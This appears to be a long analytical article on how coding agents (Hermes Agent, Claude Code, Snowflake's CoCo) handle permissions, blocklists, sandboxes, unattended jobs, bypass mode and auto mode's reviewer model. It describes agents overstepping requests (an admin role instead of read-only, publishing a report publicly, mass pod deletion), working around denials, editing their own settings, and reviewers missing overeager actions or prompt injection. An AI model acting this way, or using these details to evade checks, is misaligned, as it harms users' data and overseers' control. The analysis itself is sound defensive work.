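If a container keeps its files between sessions, Hermes Agent stores the container's working folder on the host, and running `rm -rf /` inside the container would delete the work in that folder. The rest of the host would be unaffected. A container also doesn't protect remote data that the agent can reach with an access token.

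### The operating system as the only boundary

The project does not claim that its blocklist would stop an attacker. The July 2026 text of Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy* states that "the only security boundary against an adversarial LLM is the operating system". Checks inside the program compare text that an attacker may have influenced with a list of patterns. Because a shell is a full programming language, no list can cover every way to write a command. The policy describes the approval check as a way to catch a cooperative agent's mistakes. It does not name the hardline blocklist, but it applies the same reasoning to every check that scans for patterns.

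Nous Research takes the same view of deny rules in its guide for personal machines. It describes them as protection against an "honest-but-wrong agent" and tells anyone who needs containment to use isolation.

The policy describes two forms of isolation. The first runs shell commands in a container, which confines those commands and the file-editing tools. The rest of the program stays on the host, including add-ons and the tool that runs the agent's Python scripts. The second puts the whole program in a sandbox, using either the project's own Docker setup or NVIDIA's OpenShell. The policy calls for the second form when the agent reads material the user does not control, such as web pages, incoming email or messages from a shared channel.

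Under the policy, running commands on the user's own machine while the agent reads web pages and email is outside the supported security arrangement. Hermes Agent runs commands on the user's machine by default, and reading web pages and email is an obvious use for a personal agent, so many people probably run it in a way that its developers do not support.

The policy also determines which reports the project treats as security vulnerabilities. These include ways around the operating system's isolation and leaks of the user's passwords or keys. Ways around the approval check are not included, but the developers welcome reports of them as ordinary bugs. In May 2026, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published *CVE-2026-9367 Detail* (2026), which records a weakness in the function that detects dangerous commands, with a medium severity score of 5.5 out of 10.

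The vendor did not respond when contacted about the disclosure, according to the entry, which gives no reason. The July policy may not have been in force at the time. Under that policy, the project would probably have handled the finding as an ordinary bug, because the developers do not regard the check as a boundary. That priority is defensible, since people will keep finding new ways around a pattern list. But the policy also counts it as a vulnerability when the program behaves contrary to its documentation or to what a user could reasonably expect. The documentation guarantees only that no setting turns the blocklist off, but a user who reads that it is always on and has no override flag could reasonably expect it to stop every command of the kinds it lists.

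## Scheduled jobs: what happens when nobody can answer a prompt

In an unattended run, nobody can answer an approval prompt, so the program needs a rule for handling actions that need approval. The program can wait for an answer, deny the action and let the agent continue, approve the action, or end the run.

The developer with the folder of websites might schedule a nightly clean-up for 2 am, in which the agent compresses old logs, deletes the previous day's build folder with `rm -rf`, and emails a summary. The deletion is usually harmless. But suppose that one night the agent gets the path wrong, and the command would delete a folder of customers' photographs that has no backup.

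### What each answer costs

If the program waits for an answer, the photographs are safe, and the person who knows what is in the folder decides whether to delete it. But every later step waits too, even on nights when the deletion would be harmless. In the morning, the developer finds the build folder still there, no summary, and a prompt that has been waiting since 2:01 am.

According to its changelog, Anthropic updated Claude Code on 3 November 2026 to prompt the user before a web or shell request sent their account email address over the network. Six days later, it replaced the prompt with a narrower check that refuses without asking, so that scheduled runs would no longer stop at the prompt.

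A time limit shortens the wait for an answer, but the person is still away. When a prompt in Hermes Agent expires, the program discards it and tells the agent not to retry on its own in that turn. The developer can't approve the expired prompt in the morning and has to send a new message asking for the deletion.

If the program denies the deletion and the agent carries on, the photographs survive, the logs shrink and the summary arrives. But the build folders pile up and may fill the disk after a few weeks. The agent may also look for another way to get the same result. Moving the folder elsewhere would be a good alternative. But deleting the files with a command the program doesn't check would defeat the purpose of the denial.

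What the agent does after a denial therefore depends heavily on the message it receives, which is only an instruction. In Hermes Agent, an agent running a scheduled job is instructed to find an alternative approach. In Claude Code's auto mode, according to Anthropic, the agent is instructed to find a safer path and not to try to work around the block. Version 2.1.281 had stronger wording, under which a denial covers the outcome and not only the exact command, but Anthropic withdrew it on 7 October without giving a reason.

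Of the four answers, only approving loses the photographs. People are tempted to choose it because it lets the job finish every night. Approving makes more sense for actions that are easy to undo. Since 6 October, Anthropic's scheduled tasks have published new web pages without approval if only the user can see them, but they still need approval when a page requests access to connected services.

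Ending the run stops an agent that keeps trying to make the same deletion, but it also leaves the job half done. A false alarm disrupts the schedule as much as a real one. In March 2026, Anthropic measured a false positive rate of 0.4% for its reviewer model. If every false positive ended the run and the errors were independent, a run of 100 harmless actions would have about a one in three chance of being stopped. Anthropic chose to return the denial to the agent instead, so the agent usually has to retry only once after a false positive.

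### Hermes Agent's three settings

Hermes Agent has a separate setting for each kind of unattended run, and the user can set each one to deny or approve. `cron_mode`, named after the standard Unix scheduler, covers scheduled jobs. `single_query_mode` covers a command that sends the agent one request and exits when it finishes. `unattended_mode` covers sessions that another program starts through Hermes Agent's programming interface or a webhook, an automatic message from one online service to another.

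All three default to `deny`. Nous Research makes the denial immediate because waiting for a reply that cannot come would only delay the job. The one exception is that Hermes Agent still asks if a program connected through the programming interface can show a person the request and return an answer.

These settings apply only to actions that would otherwise trigger a prompt. A command missing from the prompt list, such as `npm run db:push`, runs without a prompt whether or not anyone is available to answer.

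The settings also cover Python scripts that the agent writes and runs with a dedicated tool. Code inside a script can delete files without passing through the command checks, so in an unattended session the program approves or denies the whole script before it starts. Under `deny`, the nightly job could not use this tool even to add up file sizes, which gives the developer a reason to switch to `approve`. That setting would also approve every deletion the job attempted.

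Until April 2026, Hermes Agent silently approved all dangerous commands in scheduled jobs because no user was present to approve them. The maintainer teknium1 (2026) called this "a potential security hole" in *feat*, the pull request that added `cron_mode`. A new default ended automatic approval in the main codebase on 19 April, and anyone whose job relied on it had to set `cron_mode` to `approve`.

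After a denial, the agent receives the same kind of response as when a user answers "deny" in the terminal, and continues with the rest of the task. The change applied only to scheduled jobs. Other sessions without a user would "still auto-approve as before", according to teknium1. Nous Research later added the other two settings, modelled on `cron_mode`.

### What overrides the denial

Setting `cron_mode` to `deny` does not guarantee a denial. The table shows what happens under different settings when a nightly job tries to delete an ordinary folder.

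| Hermes Agent's settings | Result |
|---|---|
| `deny`, with nothing else changed | Blocked, and the job continues |
| `deny`, with folder deletion on the permanent allowlist | Runs |
| `deny`, with approvals off | Runs |
| `deny`, with commands running in a container | Runs inside the container |
| `approve` | Runs |
| Any of these, plus a deny rule that matches the command | Blocked |

The permanent allowlist is the easiest of these to overlook. Nous Research states that its entries also apply in unattended runs. A developer who answered "always" to a prompt about `old-site` was at the screen and could see the next command and interrupt it. Months later, that answer still allows the 2 am job to delete the photographs when nobody is there to interrupt.

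Turning approvals off in the configuration file has a similar effect, and the hardline blocklist does not cover a folder of photographs.

For a narrower approval, the developer can add the exact text of one command to the allowlist. This should let the job delete one build folder and leave the denial in place for everything else. It works only if the command is the same every night, so a folder named after the date would need a broader pattern. The developer could also write a deny rule for folders that the agent must never delete, though that rule would also apply during the day.

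### CVE-2026-9350: a session the code did not recognise

Hermes Agent's batch runner works through a set of prompts with nobody present. On 24 April 2026, five days after the change to scheduled jobs, the researcher Eric-h (2026) reported in *NousResearch hermes-agent 2026.4.16 Missing Authorization (CWE-862)* that batch runs approved every command the program had flagged as dangerous. The code had rules for several kinds of session but none for batch runs, and it approved flagged commands in any session it did not recognise. Eric-h describes this as treating unknown contexts as "implicitly safe instead of implicitly dangerous".

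GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, lists the flaw as CVE-2026-9350, affecting versions up to 2026.4.16. The entry includes a 26 May assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which recorded no exploitation but judged that attackers could automate an attack and that its technical impact would be total. The vendor did not respond, according to the entry, as with the other Hermes Agent vulnerability published that month.

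The developers already knew about the gap in general terms, because teknium1 had written that other sessions without a user would still approve automatically. They had fixed only the kind of session they were dealing with and left the rule for the others unchanged.

That rule matters more than any single setting because developers keep adding ways to start an agent, and each new one is an unknown context until somebody writes a rule for it. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for fail-safe defaults applies here too. If the code denies unknown contexts, a forgotten rule soon leads to a complaint, but if it approves them, the commands succeed and nobody has a reason to check for a missing rule.

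Users could not have fixed the problem with the settings available at the time. `cron_mode` already defaulted to `deny`, but it had no effect on batch runs. The November documentation lists approval settings for scheduled jobs, single queries, webhooks and the programming interface, but not for batch runs. It is safer to isolate the batch runner than to assume that it denies dangerous commands.

### Claude Code's scripted runs

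A script can start Claude Code with the command `claude -p`, followed by a prompt. Since version 2.1.302, released on 16 October 2026, these runs start in Manual mode unless the script sets another mode. The nightly deletion would therefore fail unless the developer had written an allow rule for it or set up another approver.

The answer was less predictable in the weeks before that release. On 29 September, Anthropic made scripted runs start in auto mode if they used a third-party model provider or had telemetry (the reporting of usage data) turned off. In those runs, a reviewer model decided whether the deletion went ahead. Two developers running the same script could have got different results because one had turned off telemetry, a setting few people would connect with permission to delete files. The October release reversed the change.

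Setting the permission mode in the script's launch command avoids this problem, because that setting overrode the default throughout. However, the mode that accepts file edits would also let the job delete folders in the working directory.

Claude Code has a mode called `dontAsk` for automated jobs with a fixed set of permissions. It denies every call that would otherwise produce a prompt. The agent can still do what Manual mode allows without asking, such as reading files in the working directory, and anything that an allow rule or a hook approves. Anthropic recommends the mode for restricted environments and for continuous integration, in which a server automatically builds and tests each change to a program. Users have to select it at launch because they can't switch to it with a key press, as they can with some other modes.

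In `dontAsk` mode, an ask rule works like a deny rule. If a rule forces a prompt before every `git push`, a nightly job in this mode cannot push at all. Most people who write such a rule would probably want that, but it may surprise someone who wrote it to monitor pushes and always answered yes. The mode also removes the agent's tool for asking the user questions.

Extensions called mods weaken the guarantee, because an installed mod can approve some calls that `dontAsk` would deny. Since 9 November, a mod's own tool calls have also run without a prompt in this mode, although deny rules and an organisation's policy still apply to them.

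Some unattended runs begin as ordinary sessions that a developer leaves open at the end of the day. Anthropic added a setting for these on 6 November, `permissions.denyInsteadOfPrompting`. With it on, the program denies any call that would otherwise wait on a prompt, and the agent continues. Claude Code already denied the most dangerous deletions if a two-minute countdown ran out.

### When the blocks keep coming

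An agent that continues after each denial can hit the same block repeatedly. Claude Code's auto mode counts the actions its reviewer model blocks, and after three in a row or 20 in total, an interactive session goes back to prompting the user. A scripted run usually has no user to prompt. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that auto mode ended the process in that case, as a backstop against a compromised or overeager agent that keeps trying to do something the user would not want.

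The rule had changed by November. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the action that reaches the limit does not run, but Claude Code lets the agent keep working. Users cannot change the limits.

The new rule suits jobs that the reviewer model misjudges. Random false positives would rarely reach the limits. At a rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to produce 20 of them. But a reviewer that lacks information about a company's servers may block the same harmless step every time, and Anthropic considers this kind of missing context the usual cause of repeated blocks. Under the March rule, three such blocks in a row would have ended the nightly job before it sent its summary.

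The drawback is that an agent with a bad plan gets more attempts. In Anthropic's March tests, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 overeager actions. If each attempt independently had a 17% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 43% of the time in three attempts and 84% of the time in ten. Real attempts at the same goal resemble one another, so these figures are only an illustration. Still, the November rule lacks the March rule's limit on attempts in the runs that people watch least.

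A developer who wants someone to step in when a scripted run reaches the limit can give the run a separate tool for answering permission prompts. Claude Code can still stop the agent's turn if Anthropic's server returns no verdict ten times in a row.

### Snowflake's advice: approve the tools in a trial run

Snowflake, a cloud data company, makes CoCo, an agent that can write code and query a customer's databases. Its desktop app can run saved tasks on a schedule. For overnight tasks, Snowflake's *Permission modes* recommends keeping the default mode, which prompts for approval of new or risky actions. Snowflake accepts that a task may stall at a prompt, and considers this safer than automatically approving a runaway agent's actions.

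To prevent the stall, Snowflake suggests that the user run a new task once by hand and approve the tools it needs. This lets the user watch the task while giving approval. Later runs can use those tools without prompting, but they will still prompt for any tool the trial run didn't use.

How much protection remains depends on what the user approved. For SQL, the database query language, an approval covers only the specific statement shown, and a different target counts as new. A task whose target changes each night could therefore keep stalling. Approval for shell commands can be broader. If the user chooses "Always allow", CoCo never prompts for that tool again on the same machine, so a developer who chooses it when the terminal is deleting a build folder has also approved the terminal for deleting the photographs.

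A trial run also cannot prevent every later prompt. CoCo always prompts before running code in a web page or reading the clipboard, so a nightly task that needs either would presumably stall every time.

The approval mode applies to the whole machine, so a change in one chat affects every chat in every project. If a developer switches Snowflake's CoCo to skip-approvals mode for an afternoon and forgets to switch back, the overnight task probably runs without prompts too. But even in this mode, CoCo asks before it creates, changes or runs a scheduled task, because the task continues after the chat has ended.

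The desktop app confines scripts on the user's machine only if the user turns on a sandbox for terminal commands. On 21 August, Snowflake released a public preview of scheduled tasks created from the command line or its web interface. According to Snowflake's *CoCo automations in CLI and Snowsight (Preview)* (2026), these tasks instead run in a sandbox that the company manages, and each run leaves a conversation that the user can inspect and continue. A mistaken `rm -rf` there would not reach the developer's laptop. But Snowflake runs each task as the user who created it, so the sandbox would not protect a database table that the user has permission to delete.

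## Claude Code: the prompts that survive bypass mode, and the switch that removes one

Hermes Agent's fixed blocklist stays on when a user turns approvals off. Claude Code's skip-approvals mode, `bypassPermissions`, also keeps a few checks, including a prompt before the agent deletes something such as the user's home folder. Anthropic changed these checks several times during 2026, and users have been able to turn off the deletion prompt since version 2.1.311.

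### Turning the mode on

In bypass mode, the agent edits files, runs shell commands and makes web requests without a permission prompt. Anthropic calls the flag that starts this mode "unsafe in most situations". It tells people to use the mode only in isolated environments, such as containers or virtual machines (simulated computers running inside a real one), where the agent cannot damage the host. It also says the mode offers no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions.

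Anthropic's engineers use bypass mode themselves. According to the blog post *Claude Code dangerously-skip-permissions*, they published the script behind an experiment in which parallel copies of Claude built a C compiler. The script ran Claude Code in an endless loop with the flag set, and it came with an instruction to run it in a container, not on the reader's actual machine.

A user has to make bypass mode available at launch, with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions` or through a default in their own settings. A related flag starts the session in another mode and adds bypass mode to the modes the user can cycle through with Shift+Tab. If auto mode is also available, it comes after bypass mode in that cycle, so a user switching from plan mode to auto mode passes through bypass mode.

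On Linux and macOS, Claude Code refuses to start in bypass mode as root, the account with unrestricted access to the machine, unless it is running inside a sandbox it recognises. The first interactive session also shows a warning, and the program closes unless the user accepts responsibility for actions taken without permission checks. Claude Code saves this acceptance in the user's settings, so it normally skips the warning in later sessions, whatever the project. Scripted runs never show the warning.

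An administrator can disable bypass mode with a managed setting. Anthropic's *Changelog* records a fix in version 2.1.110, released on 15 April 2026, that prevents hooks from switching a session into bypass mode when the administrator has disabled it.

In plan mode, the agent is supposed to research and propose changes without making them. Anthropic says that when bypass mode is available in an interactive terminal session, Claude Code stops enforcing plan mode's blocks. It still instructs the agent not to edit anything, but if the agent tries, the edit runs without a prompt. According to Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* (2026), a guide from a software vendor, this happens even if the user has only added bypass mode to the cycle. The status bar shows that plan mode is on, but the developer is relying on an instruction, as Jason Lemkin was during the code freeze at Replit.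 Scripted runs and the VS Code chat panel still enforce the blocks.

### What bypass mode leaves in place

The table shows what happens to several requests when a developer runs bypass mode in a terminal, with the other settings at their defaults.

| What the agent requests | Result |
|---|---|
| `rm -rf old-site`, inside the working directory | Runs |
| A change to Claude Code's own settings folder | Runs |
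| A command that matches a deny rule | Blocked |
| A command that matches an ask rule | Prompt |
| `rm -rf ~`, which deletes the home folder | Prompt with a two-minute limit |
| `Remove-Item` on the home folder, in PowerShell | Blocked |
| A connected service's tool that the organisation has set to "ask" | Prompt |

Allow rules have no effect in bypass mode, because the mode already approves everything they would. Hooks still run and can still block a command. According to Morph, the remaining prompts become denials in scripted runs with nobody to answer them.

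When one of a developer's sessions sends a message to another that is in bypass mode, Claude Code by default holds the message until the developer approves it. It delivers the message directly only if the sender reports that it is in bypass mode too. Anthropic presumably wants to prevent an agent with tight permissions from passing work it isn't allowed to do to one in bypass mode.

### How Claude Code recognises a dangerous deletion

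The deletion prompt covers what Anthropic calls *critical paths*. These include the root of the file system, every folder directly beneath it, the user's home folder, the working directory and every folder that contains it. According to *Claude Code dangerously-skip-permissions*, Claude Code ran an `rm -rf` starting from the root in October 2025 while the developer Mike Wolak was working on a firmware project in a nested folder. The prompt is meant to catch deletions like that.

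Before running a shell command, Claude Code checks its text, including any nested commands, for `rm` or `rmdir` with a critical path as the target. Only the target's location determines whether such a deletion triggers the prompt. In the developer's folder of websites, `rm -rf old-site` runs without a prompt because `old-site` is a subfolder of the working directory, even if it holds the only copy of customers' photographs. If the developer had started the session inside `old-site`, deleting the same folder would trigger the prompt.

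Claude Code treats some targets as critical because it can't tell from the command's text what they will be. Shell commands often use a variable for a folder's name. In `rm -rf "$BUILD"/*`, the shell replaces `$BUILD` with the stored name and empties that folder. If the variable is empty, the command becomes `rm -rf /*`, which tries to delete everything on the machine. Claude Code therefore prompts, and suggests writing the variable as `"${BUILD:?}"`, which makes the shell stop with an error if the variable is empty. The corrected command runs in bypass mode without a prompt.

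A command that the program cannot fully parse can also trigger the prompt, even if `rm` appears nowhere in it, because the part the program misread could contain a deletion. This will sometimes interrupt harmless work. On Mac and Linux, deleting folders on some mounted drives, such as a USB stick, also triggers a prompt, and users can turn that prompt off separately.

The check still misses some deletions, and in bypass mode a missed one runs like any other command. Anthropic says the check does not replace an operating-system control such as a sandbox. Morph lists three releases between 15 September and 12 November 2026 that fixed cases where the check had missed deletions in bypass mode.

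In the stricter modes, a user can pre-approve `rm` commands with an allow rule or a hook, but neither works for a critical path. This is probably because a broad approval meant for build folders would also cover the home folder.

The deletion prompt was not a hard stop even before Anthropic added the variable that removes it. A person can approve the deletion when the prompt appears, and so can a type of hook that users install to answer prompts for them.

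In a terminal, the prompt shows a two-minute countdown. Pressing any key stops the countdown, and the prompt then waits for an answer. If time runs out, Claude Code denies the deletion and tells the agent what to do instead. After three unanswered prompts, it denies further critical-path deletions immediately until the user sends a new message. If the developer is away, these prompts delay the session by about six minutes, and no flagged deletion runs.

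### How the protected part shrank and grew

The first dispute was about writing to what Claude Code calls *protected paths*, which hold a repository's state or the program's own configuration. They include the `.git` and `.claude` folders and the startup files that a shell runs when a terminal opens. Edits to these files can have effects long after the session ends. Anthropic (2026) gave this as a reason for extra prompts in version 2.1.160, released in June, and described the files as ones "that can run code".

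In early 2026, version 2.1.78 began prompting before writes to protected paths even in bypass mode. The release notes presented this as a bug fix, but many users considered it a bug. The website Robo Rhythms complained that the bypass flag no longer worked as advertised and cited a user's GitHub issue. Other users reported prompts for edits to the folder that holds the agent's skills (reusable instructions for particular tasks), even though the documentation had listed that folder as exempt.

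Anthropic reversed the change in version 2.1.126, released on 1 May. Since then, writes to protected paths have run without a prompt in bypass mode, but Anthropic's announcement said that "catastrophic removal commands still prompt as a safety net". Robo Rhythms had concluded before the reversal that Anthropic was not going to repair the flag and was offering auto mode, launched on 24 March, as a replacement.

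The reversal makes sense if prompts should be rare in a mode people choose in order to avoid them. An agent may have good reason to edit a repository's configuration several times in an afternoon, but people rarely ask one to delete a home folder. The change did reduce safety somewhat, because a bad edit to a startup file can do damage and is harder to notice than a missing home folder.

The deletion prompt then caused trouble in unattended sessions. On 18 September, according to Morph, version 2.1.277 began naming the flagged command in the prompt and suggesting the safer way to write it. Version 2.1.281 added the two-minute limit five days later so that unattended sessions would "keep going", according to Anthropic's changelog. Anthropic gave the same reason on 22 October, when version 2.1.309 made the desktop app and VS Code deny these deletions immediately in bypass mode.

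In those two apps, the October change made the check stricter. By default, a user there can no longer approve the deletion and has to run the command in a separate shell. In the terminal, Anthropic soon loosened the check with the variable introduced in version 2.1.311. That version came out between 22 October and 6 November, the dates Morph gives for versions 2.1.309 and 2.1.319. Anthropic did not list the variable among the additions in its changelog for those weeks, and the documentation covers how it works but not who asked for it.

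Bypass mode has since gained some prompts. Since 12 November, completing a sign-in to an MCP server has required confirmation in every mode that would otherwise skip it. According to Morph, version 2.1.326, released on 16 November, made some further tool calls require approval in bypass mode, or fail if nobody can answer the prompt.

### Keeping the agent away from its own settings

Besides the `.claude` folders, the protected paths include any settings file the user names at launch and the local copy of settings that an organisation distributes from Anthropic's server. In Manual mode, writing to a protected path triggers a prompt. For the `.claude` folders, the broadest approval a user can give covers edits for the rest of the session. Since 31 October, Claude Code has also rejected any stored copy of the organisation's settings that fails verification.

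A user's deny rules still block commands in bypass mode, but because that mode removes the prompt, the agent can edit the file that contains them. On 30 October, Anthropic introduced a setting called `permissions.blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories`. Anthropic says that in every permission mode, this setting blocks the agent's file-editing tools from changing settings files. It doesn't cover shell commands, so a firm limit still requires a sandbox or a container that keeps the settings out of the agent's reach.

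Settings can also arrive with a downloaded project. *CVE-2026-33068*, an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, describes a flaw that let a malicious repository put a user into bypass mode without showing the dialog that asks whether to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.53. Since version 2.1.257, released on 1 September, Claude Code has ignored any request for bypass mode in a project's settings, according to Morph. A session with such a request now starts in Manual mode.

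This is inconvenient for developers who want bypass mode in only one project. They used to be able to turn it on in the project's settings. Now they have to use a flag each time they start Claude Code there, or make bypass mode the default everywhere, which is riskier.

On 29 September, Anthropic extended the same approach to sandboxes, so a project's settings can no longer turn off or widen a sandbox that an administrator requires. Cloud sessions ignore bypass mode when any settings file sets it as the default.

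Environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts, control the deletion prompt. Claude Code's settings files can supply many such variables, but the program ignores the ones that remove the countdown or the deletion prompt unless they are set in the environment that launches it. Editing a settings file during a task therefore doesn't turn the prompt off, nor does a line in a downloaded project's settings.

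The variable that removes the deletion prompt also has no effect in a copy of Claude Code that the agent starts from inside a session. Anthropic warns against relying on that restriction as a security boundary. These measures make it harder for an agent to loosen its own limits by accident, but they are not enough to stop an agent that has unrestricted access to the machine and is trying to get around them.

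### Turning off the last deletion prompt

When a developer sets the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS` to 1 and starts a session in bypass mode, `rm -rf ~`, which deletes the home folder, can run without a prompt. So can commands that Claude Code could not fully parse. Claude Code normally prints a line at startup showing whether the variable is in effect.

Several conditions keep the prompt on anyway. The variable does nothing in the desktop app, the VS Code chat panel or background sessions. It also does nothing if the program cannot read the organisation's managed settings, or if a deny or ask rule covers the shell, file-editing or file-reading tools. The last condition protects people who have asked for limits, but it also means that a developer in a container cannot use Claude Code's own rules to block `git push` while letting every deletion run. If the developer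 removes the deny rule during the session, the prompt stays on until a restart.

There is a good case for setting the variable on a disposable machine. If a container holds only a copy of the code and the developer rebuilds it for each task, losing its home folder wastes only a few minutes. The prompt still interrupts ordinary clean-up commands that contain a variable and commands that are merely hard to parse, and in an unattended run those commands are denied. Users made a similar complaint in the spring, when the program kept asking about protected paths after they had explicitly chosen to skip permissions. Hermes Agent similarly turns off its blocklist in containers.

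But Hermes Agent turns the blocklist off because commands are running in a container, whereas Claude Code relies on the user to judge whether the environment is isolated. Anthropic says to set the variable only in an isolated environment "whose contents you can afford to lose", yet none of the conditions it lists requires isolation, so the variable also works on a laptop that holds the only copy of someone's files. Claude Code already recognises some sandboxes and waives the root check inside them, so Anthropic could have required the same recognition here.

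The variable can also stay set after it is no longer needed. A developer who adds it to a shell startup file to avoid retyping it sets it for every later session started from that shell. The line at startup is a reminder, but people stop reading messages they see every day. Anthropic seems to expect that some people will forget they set the variable, since it advises anyone who sees the line unexpectedly to look for it in places such as the shell's startup file.

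The forum post *--dangerously-skip-permissions* objects more generally to running coding agents without restrictions, which it says is common even among people who work on AI safety. It grants that no catastrophic accident has happened so far, but expects models to become more dangerous and argues that people should know where their red lines are. The deletion prompt used to set one such line for everyone in bypass mode. It stays on by default, so people who have not thought about the question are still protected. The variable mainly exposes people who set it for a container and later forget about it.

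The practical loss is probably small, because people could already approve these deletions and the check missed some of them. However, the September and October changes weaken the case for the variable. Unattended sessions no longer wait indefinitely at the prompt, and the agent can often rewrite a flagged command so that it passes. The remaining uses are jobs that need to delete a critical path and jobs whose commands the program cannot parse. Most of these could run in a recognised sandbox, so requiring one would have caused their users little trouble.

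PowerShell users have no such variable for `Remove-Item`. The block on deleting the home folder applies even in a container the developer is about to discard. Anthropic does not explain why the same deletion triggers a hard stop in one shell and an optional prompt in the other.

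## Claude Code's auto mode: a second model as the approver

Auto mode is Anthropic's alternative for people who would otherwise turn on bypass mode to avoid prompts. It relies on a reviewer model that Anthropic calls the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in this mode from 14 August. Other plans followed in the autumn.

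### How an action reaches the reviewer

Suppose the developer with the folder of websites asks Claude Code to "clean up the pull request" for a new homepage. The agent edits two files, runs the tests with `npm test`, and then requests a forced push, which would overwrite the shared copy of the branch.

Claude Code applies the developer's own rules first, so a narrow allow rule for `npm test` lets the tests run without review. But auto mode suspends broad allow rules, such as those that permit any shell command or every command beginning with `python`, until the user leaves the mode. These rules would let the commands that could do the most damage skip review. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 5% of active command-line users allowed every shell command, and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter such as Python, which allowed nearly as much.

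Anthropic concedes that its list of broad rules will always be incomplete. A narrow rule can also let through a harmful variant of a command that the rule's author did not foresee. Anthropic says users can suspend all shell allow rules in auto mode with the setting `autoMode.classifyAllShell`, but they then have to wait for a review of almost every shell command.

Next, Claude Code approves the actions it treats as safe, including reading files and editing them in the working directory, so the two edits to the homepage go through. Anthropic exempted such edits because reviewing them would delay routine coding and because the developer can inspect and undo them with version control. Edits to protected paths still need a review.

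Almost everything else goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. The exception is deleting critical paths, which by default triggers the same two-minute terminal prompt as in bypass mode.

The review has two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass. If the first stage flags an action, the model reads the same material again and reasons before deciding. Reasoning about every command would be slow and expensive, but the quick verdict alone would block too many actions. The stages differ only in their final instruction, so the second can reuse most of the first one's computation.

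The reviewer applies rules written in ordinary sentences to what a command would do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer checks the contents of the script. Forced pushes are on the default block list, which Anthropic revises often. In March the list included pushing directly to a repository's main branch. By November Anthropic allowed that by default, and the list included actions such as disabling a test that guards a security feature.

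If the reviewer blocks the forced push, the agent receives the reason and continues working, perhaps with an ordinary push. If repeated blocks cause approval prompts to return, auto mode resumes once the developer approves the action in the prompt.

### What the reviewer reads

In the March 2026 design, the reviewer received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and the program removed the agent's explanations. Anthropic wanted the reviewer to judge the action alone, because an agent can give persuasive reasons for a bad one, such as that the user implicitly approved it earlier. The reviewer can therefore also block a harmful action by a model that conceals its reasoning, if the action itself breaks a rule.

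The program also removed the output of the agent's tools to guard against prompt injection. If a web page tells the agent to send its passwords to a strange address, the reviewer sees only an attempt to send passwords to an address the user never mentioned, which is enough reason to block it.

Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs for the reviewer. When it added the agent's explanations and the tool output, the reviewer did worse on a set of overeager actions. When it removed the user's messages as well, the reviewer missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

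Under this design, if the agent cancels a job called `abc123` that the user never named, the reviewer cannot determine whether the agent found that name in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepted this drawback but has since added some information back. By November, the reviewer also read the project's `CLAUDE.md` file of instructions. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code also checks for such work and gives the reviewer the result.

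An agent can also delegate part of a task to a second agent, called a subagent. A reviewer that saw only the subagent's session would mistake the delegated task for a request from the user, and everything in it would seem authorised. So the reviewer checks the task before the subagent starts, while it can still see the user's original request. It checks again when the subagent finishes, in case the subagent read something hostile while working. If this second check fails, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, with a warning added.

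Anthropic has described three cases from its internal use in which auto mode stopped an agent's action. In the first, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control. A blocklist would probably have allowed this because granting a role is an ordinary command, but the reviewer could compare the role with the request. In the second, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In the third, an agent in a long session tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of containers on a computing cluster) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors.

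### The March 2026 error rates

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode on 25 March 2026. It tested the reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
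| 52 overeager actions | False negative rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | False negative rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts the number of harmless actions blocked from about 850 to 40 in 10,000. But it also reverses some correct blocks, which more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through. Anthropic evidently preferred fewer interruptions, which makes sense for a mode meant to replace bypass mode, where all 52 overeager actions would have run.

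The 17% figure is much less certain than the others. It corresponds to about nine misses out of 52 actions, so one more miss would raise it by two percentage points. If the 52 actions were a random sample of overeager behaviour, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 30%. For the false positive rate, the same calculation gives 0.3% to 0.5%.

Anthropic collected the 52 overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed. Those may well be subtler, and a reviewer model might find them harder to catch too. A larger set would help, but Anthropic can add a case only after an agent attempts something dangerous in a real session and somebody records it.

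In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but found something in the conversation that looked like approval and did not check whether it covered the action. The developer's request to "clean up the pull request" is an example. A forced push is one way to do that, but the developer did not mention it and may not know that it can erase a colleague's work. The reviewer can also treat approval of a similar earlier action as approval of the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

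Under auto mode's current documentation, a user can clear a block only by naming both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch to overwrite. "You can force-push" is not enough. Each approval covers one action unless the user says it is a standing approval. The standard is sound, but it is still an instruction that a model has to follow, and in the March misses the model failed to apply a similar one.

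Anthropic described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who skip all prompts, but arguably a step backwards for people who review each action carefully. Anthropic's later comparison with human reviewers suggests that few people review actions that carefully.

Even a low false positive rate also makes the number of blocks in normal use hard to interpret. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block, so we can't tell from the Gusto figure alone how many of the blocks were justified.

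### Independent tests with vague requests

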